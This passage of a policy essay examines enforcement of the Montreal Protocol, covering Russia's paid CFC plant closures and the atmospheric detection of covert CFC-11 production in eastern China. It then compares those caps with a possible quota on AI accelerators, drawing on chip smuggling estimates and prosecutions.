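Several things help explain why the producers accepted so little. Their profits were smaller than their sales, and their domestic market was disappearing. The Bank expected Russian demand to fall to about 2,500 tonnes in 2001, less than 2 per cent of capacity. The government had promised to ban production anyway. The fall of the rouble had also more than tripled the payment's value in local currency, from about 150 million roubles at the end of 1997 to 510 million a year later, though inflation took away part of that gain.

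Grants to convert users were more expensive, at $4.49 for each kilogram of annual consumption ended. The cost ranged from $1.46 at Sibiar to $135.80 at a refrigeration repair company in Orenburg. Small repair companies needed recovery machines and training, but each used only a few tonnes of CFCs a year.

The Bank misleadingly claims that the programme eliminated 17,645 ODP tonnes a year, beating its original target of 15,354. It reached that total by adding the production it had helped to close to the consumption it had helped to end, so a kilogram of CFC-12 that Chimprom made and a spray-can factory used would count twice. The original target covered only consumption, and the Bank puts the consumption that the programme ended at 8,968 ODP tonnes, 42 per cent below the target. Most of the shortfall arose because users had already gone out of business or reduced production.

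### What brought Russia into compliance

Russia's CFC consumption fell from about 40,700 tonnes in 1992–93 to 7,200 in 1998, before the plants had received any money. Most of this fall was due to economic collapse. By May 1999, grants had eliminated only about 2,500 tonnes of annual use. Even if all of that reduction came before the end of 1998, it would account for less than 8 per cent of the fall.

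Aid mattered more in ending the CFC use and production that remained. The surviving spray-can makers still used thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year, and grants paid for most of the large ones to convert. The CFC plants were still running, and their output in 2000 shows how quickly they could expand. The recession alone would probably have left a smaller industry supplying repair companies and foreign buyers for years. The Russian government contributed no money to the projects that helped CFC users convert, so it probably would not have compensated the producers itself.

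The trade restriction in decision VII/18 probably helped too, but its effect is hard to measure. Russia's export controls were fully in place by the end of 1997. The next year, sales to CIS countries fell by 58 per cent, from 1,660 to 704 tonnes, while all other exports fell by 85 per cent, from about 2,290 to 330. The larger drop outside the CIS is what we would expect if the controls worked, but Chinese competition could have had the same effect, and the figures cover only declared exports. Whatever the cause, having fewer foreign customers would have made the plants less valuable and their owners more willing to accept the donors' offer.

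Spare capacity made the plants cheaper to close, because an owner loses little by scrapping a production line that has no orders. But it did not by itself make them close, and the idle lines were still dangerous because they allowed output to double in two years.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars disagree about why states comply with treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the "managerial" view, which holds that states generally intend to comply with the treaties they sign. On this view, states usually fail because the rules are unclear, because they lack money or administrative capacity, or because social and economic change takes time. Chayes and Chayes argued that reporting, discussion and practical help therefore work better than punishment, which is costly and rarely used.

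Russia's behaviour largely fits the idea of a state that was willing to comply but needed time and money. It reported its problem in advance and kept cooperating after the Parties overruled it in Vienna. Many of its companies could not afford new equipment, and when donors paid for it, most of the companies that received it converted. The World Bank also helped Russia build a licensing system and collect better data.

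The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered the managerial school in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They pointed out that states may comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. A more demanding treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance therefore does not show that enforcement is unnecessary.

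Before 1996, Russia stayed within its limits without any enforcement because its industry had collapsed. Once the limit fell to zero and required real sacrifices, Russia could not or would not comply. Its record in 1999 and 2000 also counts against relying on good intentions, since the plants doubled their output and the government missed its targets despite repeated commitments to the phase-out. Production stopped only when the ban took effect and the enterprises still had 70 per cent of their money to earn.

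The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that because no world government can force a state to remain in a treaty, a successful agreement must make staying in and complying more attractive than leaving. He credited much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions and its payments to countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. Russia stood to lose both its remaining lawful exports and its foreign aid.

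Both schools can claim the aid as evidence. The grants to users fit the managerial account best because they paid for equipment and training that companies lacked. The Special Initiative looks more like a purchase. Closing a plant costs far less than building one, and the enterprises could use the money to develop other products. The donors also protected themselves against broken promises with inspections, delayed payment and a duty to repay.

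Events after the closure support this cautious approach. The Russian government lost interest in the programme, and about $7.7 million in GEF money for further conversions went unused, mainly because of the government's delays. The CFC plants still stayed closed. By then, restarting them would have meant repairing or replacing equipment and winning back customers, most of whom had switched to substitutes, so keeping the plants closed no longer depended much on the government's commitment.

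Russia's case is weaker evidence of what enforcement can do against a determined state, because its government needed foreign money and its CFC producers had lost most of their customers. If the plants had been busy and profitable, the donors' $24.7 million would probably not have been enough to close them, and the Parties would have had to offer far more or threaten something worse than a partial limit on exports.

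## How secret CFC-11 production was found after the ban

In the 2010s, producers secretly began making CFC-11, probably for insulating foam. Scientists discovered this by measuring the air. The donors who paid for Russia's closures had known which seven enterprises made CFCs and could send inspectors to all of them, but no government had reported the new producers. Many smugglers of the 1990s had diverted CFCs that others made openly. The new producers broke the ban by making CFC-11 at all, and any they sold to a foam factory in the same country never passed through customs.

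### How measurements of air reveal emissions

CFC-11 has no natural source, and almost nothing removes it from the atmosphere except ultraviolet light at high altitude. When the concentration is falling, emissions can be worked out from two quantities:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

The amount of CFC-11 destroyed each year is the total in the atmosphere divided by the average lifetime of a molecule. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 1.7 per cent is destroyed each year.

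Scientists measure the concentration of CFC-11 in parts per trillion (ppt), and 1 ppt throughout the atmosphere amounts to about 24,300 tonnes. The table applies the formula to the years before and after the rise. The published estimates come from the 2018 paper and its 2021 follow-up, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues.

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
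|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 232 ppt |
| Destroyed per year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.30 ppt | 4.03 ppt |
| Measured fall per year | 2.10 ppt | 1.16 ppt |
| Emissions per year | 2.20 ppt | 2.87 ppt |
| Emissions per year, in tonnes | 53,000 | 70,000 |
| Published estimate, in tonnes | 54,000 | 69,000 |

Without emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would have fallen by about 4 ppt a year. It fell more slowly because CFC-11 was still entering the air, much of it from old foam and cooling equipment.

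The assumed lifetime strongly affects the estimated level of emissions but hardly affects the increase. With a lifetime of 52 years, the two results become 64,000 and 80,000 tonnes, and the difference between them shrinks only from 17,000 to 16,000 tonnes. Errors in the rate of fall affect the increase more. An error of 0.1 percentage points a year in the 2014–2018 rate would shift the result by about 5,600 tonnes, a third of the apparent increase.

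### The rise after 2012

Stephen Montzka and his colleagues at NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, collected air in flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites and analysed it on two separate instruments. Automatic instruments at six of the sites also took readings several times a day. All three sets of measurements showed that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

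The team used a more detailed version of the calculation above, which allowed for the time air takes to move between the hemispheres and the stratosphere. They estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, up 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year from the 2002–2012 average. Yet governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Two other measurements suggested a new source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as expected if emissions in the north had increased. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, concentrations of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. The team used weather data to trace the polluted air back towards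 eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues tested several explanations that did not involve new production:

- **Changing winds.** If less air reached the stratosphere, sunlight would destroy less CFC-11. Simulations with real weather data suggested that this might account for up to half of the estimated increase. But when the team held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated difference between the hemispheres did not grow.
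- **Leaks from old products.** The share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, which the team thought improbable. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions in rich countries first, but American emissions fell from 2008 to 2014.
- **Accidental by-products.** Factories can form some CFC-11 while making HCFC-22, but the team expected the quantity to be small and the factories to capture most of it.

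That left unreported production as the most likely cause. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist outside the team, described it to the Associated Press (2018) as "rogue production."

### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Remote sites are good for measuring global totals because the air there is well mixed. To locate a source, scientists need stations close enough to detect its pollution before it spreads. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers looked for short peaks above the background concentration, used weather models to work out where the air had been, and calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the peaks.

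They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a later assessment for the Protocol's members, gave a wider range of 60 ± 40 per cent.

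The rest of the increase is still unexplained. The two stations could reliably observe only an area holding about 35 per cent of China's population, so some of the missing emissions may have come from elsewhere in the country. Some may also have come from other parts of the world, since few regions had stations that could detect them.

### The foam makers and the earlier closure agreement

Air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. Much of the evidence for that came from *Blowing It*, a July 2018 report on Chinese foam makers by the Environmental Investigation Agency. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told the agency's investigators that they used CFC-11. The companies were not a random sample, so their answers cannot show what share of the industry was involved. But the answers were consistent with reporting by the New York Times and with the location of the emissions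 that Rigby and colleagues published the following year.

The Multilateral Fund had already paid China to stop making CFCs. Under a 1999 agreement, it promised China $150 million to close its CFC plants by 2010, and China ended production for ordinary uses in 2007. The $150 million came to about $3.40 per kilogram of China's 1996 output of 44,000 tonnes, twice what the Special Initiative had cost per kilogram of Russia's 1997 output.

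The agreement covered known plants and did little to discourage new producers. By 2013 the Fund also had no instalments left to withhold under the agreement, although it was still financing China's phase-out of other chemicals.

A newcomer could start making CFC-11 cheaply. The raw materials, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, remained on the market because factories lawfully use them to make other chemicals. Foam makers can also accept a less pure product than refrigeration companies can, so a small plant supplying them needs less equipment. The Protocol's technical advisers concluded in 2019 that the likely sources included very small, basic plants and larger plants built for HCFC-22.

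Demand for CFC-11 also remained in China. Many Chinese foam makers had switched to HCFC-141b, which was itself due for phase-out, and developing countries had to freeze their HCFC consumption in 2013. CFC-11 was cheaper and worked well in the same foams. In Russia, by contrast, a restarted plant would have had few customers.

### China's response

China inspected foam and chemical companies in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. Montzka and colleagues noted in 2021 that the inspectors had found far less CFC-11 production than the atmospheric data implied. The inspectors may have missed most of the producers, or the producers may have stopped before the inspections.

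The environment ministry disputed the finding that eastern China was responsible for so much of the increase. It nevertheless agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

The Parties discussed the emissions in November 2018 and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. The Parties never found China in non-compliance over CFC-11. The Implementation Committee normally starts from a country's own figures, and China had reported no excess. Another government could have filed a complaint, but the first study to tie the emissions to a particular country appeared only in May 2019. By then emissions were falling and China was taking action, which left little reason to threaten it with a trade suspension. China reported on its enforcement to the Multilateral Fund's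 executive committee instead.

The case also differed legally from Russia's because Russia's government had authorised its plants to exceed the limit, whereas China's had banned the production and said it was enforcing the ban. China was still responsible for any excess, but the Committee could not have calculated it because nobody knew how much the hidden plants had made.

The CFC-11 episode was the first known case of large-scale covert production. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, described it as the first known substantive violation of the Protocol, but that overlooks Russia's open CFC production after 1996.

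### How long detection took

| Event | Date | Time since emissions began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected emissions begin | 2013 | |
| Montzka presents the slowdown at scientific meetings | 2016 | About 3 years |
| First paper on the global increase | May 2018 | About 5 years |
| Paper locating much of it in eastern China | May 2019 | About 6 years |
| Emissions return to their 2008–2012 level | 2019 | About 6 years |
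| Papers confirm the fall | February 2021 | About 8 years |

Peer review took only six months of this time. Most of the delay came from having to distinguish a real increase from ordinary variation, especially because a strong El Niño disturbed air circulation in 2015–16. In the title of his 2016 talks, Montzka still asked whether changes in atmospheric transport could be the cause. The environmental group NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* also mentions the time scientists spent checking their results. Even under ideal conditions there would have been a lag, because the team's method required measurements up to the middle of the following year to estimate one year's emissions.

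Global emissions fell quickly once the problem was public, dropping by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 to about 52,000 tonnes. A companion study again used the Korean and Japanese stations and found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. This accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the global decline, so producers or users in other regions probably cut back too. The pandemic cannot explain the fall, which happened before it began.

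"We raised a red flag," Montzka told Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, and that warning does look connected to the fall in CFC-11 emissions. The 2021 papers credit enforcement in China and elsewhere. But some production may have stopped before the first paper came out. Factories often make CFC-12 together with CFC-11, and Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's CFC-12 emissions fell suddenly in about 2016. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both, fell in about 2017. Foam makers could have kept using stockpiled CFC-11 after that. Publicity and enforcement probably ended the remaining production sooner, but these dates make it hard to attribute the whole decline to them.

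### How much the hidden plants made

For 2012–2019, Chipperfield and colleagues estimated total unexpected emissions at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows how much CFC-11 would have leaked from old products anyway. They got the lower figure by assuming that emissions would otherwise have continued along their 2002–2012 trend, and the higher one by using an inventory of old foams and equipment, which implies that leaks should have been much smaller.

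Production must have been larger than emissions, since most foam is designed to hold its gas. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10 per cent of CFC-11 escapes during production, and that foam makers lose another 17 to 50 per cent of what they receive. Together, these losses amount to 20 to 55 per cent of the CFC-11 produced. If they caused 20,000 tonnes of extra emissions in a year, the plants must have made about 36,000 to 98,000 tonnes.

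Montzka and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation and estimated that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The top of the range looks doubtful, because developing countries together reported making less than 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year when their legal production peaked in the late 1990s. But even the low end is well above the total output of Russia's seven enterprises in 1997. At these rates, the hidden plants would have made 125,000 to 500,000 tonnes in the five years before the first paper appeared.

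The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the emissions would delay global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years. Foam that contains the illegal CFC-11 will add to the damage as it ages. The 2021 papers estimated that the extra amount stored in foam was 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes worldwide, and no more than 112,000 tonnes in eastern China.

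### Monitoring after 2019

When the 2021 papers came out, Ray Weiss, a scientist who helps run an international measurement network, said that the Parties were taking steps to expand monitoring in key regions (University of Bristol, 2021). The Parties have since discussed where to put new stations, particularly in the global South, and who would pay for them.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 acknowledged that the gaps in monitoring mattered but still could not agree on operating arrangements for countries that might host stations. They were also discussing data sharing and legal liability. A host government might reasonably worry that a station on its territory would produce evidence against it. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma avoided that problem because they were downwind of China, in other countries.

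Meanwhile, the existing monitoring network is shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses new atmospheric measurements to fill a gap in the evidence after 2020 and concludes that the phase-out succeeded. Because plants usually make CFC-12 and CFC-11 together, this is also indirect evidence against a large revival of CFC-11 production. It is weaker evidence against the existence of a small plant that makes almost pure CFC-11 for foam.

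### What air measurements can and cannot detect

| Activity | What the measurements show |
|---|---|
| Large covert production, with much of the gas escaping | An unexplained rise, after several years |
| A plant making a few hundred tonnes | Nothing in global data; perhaps a signal at a nearby station |
| Smuggling of lawfully made CFCs | No change in the global total |
| CFCs sealed in foam or kept in storage | Nothing until they leak |
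| Leaks from permitted industrial uses | A rise that may look like a violation |

The 2018 paper's estimate of the global increase in emissions had a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes a year. As a rule of thumb, scientists might need an increase of twice that, 10,000 tonnes, to be confident of it. Even if 55 per cent of the gas escaped early, producers could make 18,000 tonnes a year for foam without raising emissions that much. By the same standard, North Korea's excess HCFC production in 2024 was far too small to show up in global data.

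Another reason atmospheric measurements cannot reveal smuggling is that a tonne of CFC-12 adds the same amount to the atmosphere whether a garage in Miami or a lawful buyer in Mexico releases it. Measurements from regional stations might show that emissions had moved, but not whether the gas came from a smuggled cylinder or one that a dealer had stored before the ban.

Stored CFCs make it hard to tell when a violation has ended. In 2019, emissions could still have been 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what old products should have released, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. Some of that excess may have come from foam that factories made illegally years earlier, and some from plants still running. Better inventories would narrow the range. *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one for China, but an inventory based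 on official production figures would leave out what hidden plants made.

Permitted uses add to the uncertainty. The Protocol exempts feedstock on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, they projected that 3.6 per cent would escape between 2024 and 2100 without further measures, delaying the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Because permitted uses also produce emissions, if a station detects a plume from a chemical plant, investigators still need the plant's records, or access to the site, to find out whether anyone has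 broken the rules.

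## How AI chips compare with CFCs as a capped good

Very few companies can make AI accelerators, so a fab quota would be easier to enforce at the factory than the cap on CFCs was, but enforcement would mostly be harder once the chips had left the factory.

| Feature | CFCs | AI accelerators | Enforcing a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Plants in many countries | One company makes nearly all leading chips | Easier |
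| New plant | Can be small and cheap | Tens of billions of dollars | Easier |
| Substitutes | Did the same job with less harm | Serve the very use that the cap targets | Harder |
| Installed equipment | Old machines that needed refills | Data centres that keep expanding | Harder |
| Useful life | Indefinite in a sealed cylinder | About four years for the most advanced work | Slightly easier |
| Value per kilogram | $44 | Roughly $20,000 | Harder |
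| Single units | Indistinguishable | Unique serial numbers | Easier |
| Strategic importance | Low | High | Harder |

Some of these features matter more than others. Serial numbers, for example, may help catch a smuggler, but they will not stop a great power that has decided to exceed its quota.

### Who can make the chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, to designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC in turn relies on a few suppliers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, Russia alone had seven producers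 of CFCs and halons in 1997.

The main exception is China, where Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate supply chain. Epoch AI's comparison puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei would account for a fifth of the two companies' output under a quota that counted chips, but only about 4 per cent under one weighted by performance. Russia made about a tenth of the world's reported CFCs in 1997, a larger share than Huawei now has when chips are weighted by performance.

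A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, according to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026). Even $20 billion would be about 800 times what donors set aside for all seven Russian enterprises. Even a state that can afford a fab cannot get one quickly. The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. If it is right, a rich state with a strong motive will have needed more than a decade to replace one supplier.

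The high cost of fabs also gives their owners a reason to resist a cap, since they need to keep the plants busy. Russia's CFC producers, by contrast, were using a ninth of their capacity and had little to lose. But a fab that makes fewer AI chips can make other chips instead, and phone makers and other customers could take up some of the spare capacity. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of the supply of advanced logic chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on components.

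### Substitutes and growing demand

Car owners who paid $300 to convert their air conditioners from CFCs kept their cars cool and did much less damage to the ozone layer. Switching to a substitute for AI accelerators, however, can undermine the quota, because the other chips do the work it is supposed to limit. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that after a crackdown on smuggling in 2026, Chinese buyers repurposed gaming chips and bid up the price of old servers. Regulators would have to bring every good substitute under the quota or accept that some of this work would continue outside it.

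Some substitutes are too inefficient to matter much. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk estimated that 10,000 laptops would have needed about a month to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The laptops would have cost $24 million, compared with $4 million to $12 million for the original training. The article called this infeasible because widely separated computers exchange data too slowly.

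Better software also substitutes for chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect improved algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, and suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. A fixed number of accelerators would support more capable AI each year, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whenever it escapes.

Demand for CFCs came largely from old machines that needed refills, and it shrank as owners scrapped them. Demand for AI chips grows because companies want to train larger models and serve more users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If governments froze output and demand kept growing at that rate, buyers would want about six times the permitted supply after two years. Higher prices would discourage some of them, but the black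 market would not end on its own the way the one for CFC-12 eventually did.

Aging makes a chip quota a little easier to enforce, because a dealer's hoard of AI chips loses value over time, whereas CFC-12 keeps in its cylinder. Epoch AI found that a leading chip was typically last used to train a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day, 3.9 years after the chip's release. But that figure comes from a period when better chips arrived constantly, and old chips hold their value when new ones are scarce. James reports that in China the price of servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips tripled to as much as $82,000.

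The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A production limit would not cover these chips, just as the Protocol's annual limits did not cover stockpiled CFCs.

### A tonne of CFC-12 and one accelerator

In January 1997, CFC-12 sold on the black market for up to $20 a pound, or about $44,000 a tonne. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a leading accelerator in 2026, at roughly $40,000, so one accelerator bought legally costs nearly as much as a tonne of smuggled refrigerant did at that price.

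The value per kilogram is based on assumed weights of 2 kilograms for an accelerator with its circuit board and cooling plate, and 150 kilograms for a server with eight accelerators. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000, rounded to $600,000 in the table.

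| Good | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12, US black market, 1997 | $44,000 | 1,000 kg | $44 |
| B300 accelerator, ordinary price | $40,000 | 2 kg (assumed) | $20,000 |
| B300 server, US price | $600,000 | 150 kg (assumed) | $4,000 |
| B300 server, top price in China | $3.4 million | 150 kg (assumed) | about $22,700 |

Per kilogram, the accelerator is worth about 450 times as much as the refrigerant. If it weighed 10 kilograms instead of 2, it would still be worth about 90 times as much per kilogram. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so adjusting for inflation cuts these ratios by about half.

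Small loads of AI chips are therefore far more profitable to smuggle than small loads of CFCs. The driver who brought 240 pounds of CFC-12 into Arizona could have sold it for $4,800 at most, about an eighth of the price of one B300. Ten thousand bare accelerators would weigh about 20 tonnes, slightly more than the refrigerant in one shipping container, and cost $400 million.

A kilogram of CFC-12 damages the ozone layer equally wherever it leaks, but a few smuggled chips do little harm if the quota is meant to limit the largest AI systems. Frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Although smugglers can carry them in small lots, the buyer must eventually run them together.

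Chips are also much easier to trace than cylinders of refrigerant. Manufacturers already give advanced chips unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, and the Asterisk article proposed a registry that would record each chip's owner. A customs officer could then look up a chip's number, and a chip made outside the quota would have no valid entry.

A registry works only if inspectors see the real chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a U.S. indictment in which prosecutors allege that defendants deceived the people who came to count 2,107 servers.

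### Chip smuggling in 2025 and 2026

The closest evidence comes from US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The estimates below count either chips or H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2022.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
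| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first estimate is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the other two, Epoch AI's own and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's central estimate equals about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

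Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up alleged cases from indictments and journalism, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the three estimates is encouraging, but the evidence behind them is weaker than it appears. Two alleged schemes account for almost 90 per cent of the documented computing power. American prosecutors have charged people over one of them, and the other is known mainly from press reports. The estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

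Trade statistics support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Wrong customs codes or goods in transit could explain part of the difference, as they could with CFCs. But the missing records here are of exports, whereas the suspicious CFC figures from Asia were missing imports. This makes sense because the exporting side restricts the chip trade. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

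Strategic importance makes enforcement harder partly because a government that wants more accelerators has little reason to turn smuggled ones away. American and European customs services wanted to keep smuggled CFCs out, even if some were slow to look for them. But strategic importance also makes exporting governments work harder at enforcement. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

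Prosecutions have also increased. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, with some guilty pleas and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers. A broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, but a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that American authorities arrested a technology company owner in October over more than $300 million of servers.

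Taiwan charged nine people in August in connection with 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. One of the accused is an Nvidia manager, the first employee of the company known to have been indicted for illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

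Black-market prices rose steeply during 2026. Epoch AI's April report put resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. According to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), traders said in June that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, the earlier price was about $570,000, close to the American price implied by Ferreira's figures. If American prices were similar then, smuggled servers must have been plentiful. By late November the markup had reached five to six times.

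As with CFC-12 in the 1990s, a rising price suggests that smuggling had become harder. But growing demand would also have raised the price, and we cannot separate the two causes from the reports.

All of this smuggling diverted chips that TSMC had made openly, and a fab quota would have counted every one. Such smuggling can give a country more than its share, but it cannot raise world production above the cap. The record of chip smuggling is therefore much better evidence about whether governments can control who gets chips than about whether they can limit how many are made.

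### What would deter a chip smuggler

The formula used earlier for a container of CFCs also gives the chance of capture at which smuggling chips stops being profitable. Ten B300 servers at $600,000 each cost $6 million. Reselling them at twice the purchase price would bring a profit of $6 million, rising to $27 million at 5.5 times the purchase price.

| Penalty | Deterrent chance of capture, resale at 2 times cost | Deterrent chance of capture, resale at 5.5 times cost |
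|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 82% |
| $1 million | 46% | 79% |
| $10 million | 27% | 63% |
| $100 million | 5% | 20% |

Nobody has measured how likely smuggled chips are to be seized. Epoch AI assumes in its model that about 25 per cent of smuggled computing power is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based the assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure includes smuggling that journalists or prosecutors uncover after delivery, so the chance of losing a particular shipment is probably lower.

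With a 25 per cent chance of capture, a $12 million penalty would deter a shipment of ten servers at the lower price, but the higher price would require a $75 million penalty, about twice the record $37 million fine on Refrigeration U.S.A. These figures are based on gross profits, which leave out transport and middlemen, and $3.4 million is the top of the reported price range. Even so, a crackdown that raises the price also raises the reward for smugglers who still get through.

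The calculation may understate how much prison and the loss of a career deter some of the people involved. Several of the accused held senior jobs at established companies and had more to lose than a refrigerant dealer in Miami. But the buyer keeps the servers when investigators catch a smuggler after delivery.

### Whether the Protocol was an easy case

One objection to using the Protocol as a precedent is that CFCs were unusually easy to cap. Fairly few companies made them, substitutes were cheap, and the large chemical companies could support the phase-out because they sold the substitutes. If smuggling and secret production occurred even under these conditions, governments should expect worse evasion under a cap on AI chips.

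Chip-making is even more concentrated than CFC production was, which supports the case for a fab quota, mainly because it makes covert production harder. The secret CFC-11 plants in China were possible because a small plant cost little and the raw materials were on open sale. Even a small plant for advanced chips would be expensive, and the raw materials it needs are not on open sale.

Concentrated production does much less to prevent diversion. Almost every leading accelerator comes from one company, yet smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them to China. The objection about substitutes still holds, because the alternatives to an accelerator serve the same purpose.

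Industry support is less clear-cut. A quota would raise the price of each chip, and companies with an allocation would keep the difference unless governments taxed it away, which might win over some producers. But an industry whose output of computing power is growing 2.5 times a year would give up many future sales, and it has no harmless replacement to sell.

Concentration in the chip supply chain may also fade, partly because governments have used it against their rivals. American controls gave China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. In 2025, China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the United States had just allowed its companies to sell there again. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The argument from concentration is therefore strong for this decade but uncertain after it, whereas the CFC producers' position only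 weakened with time.

### Signs of a hidden chip factory

There is no known case of a secret fab making AI accelerators. The collected smuggling cases are weak evidence that none exists, because investigators were looking for diverted chips rather than secret fabs. The difficulty of building a fab is a better reason to think so.

The closest known case involves chip parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. TSMC had made the dies in its ordinary fabs, so this was also diversion.

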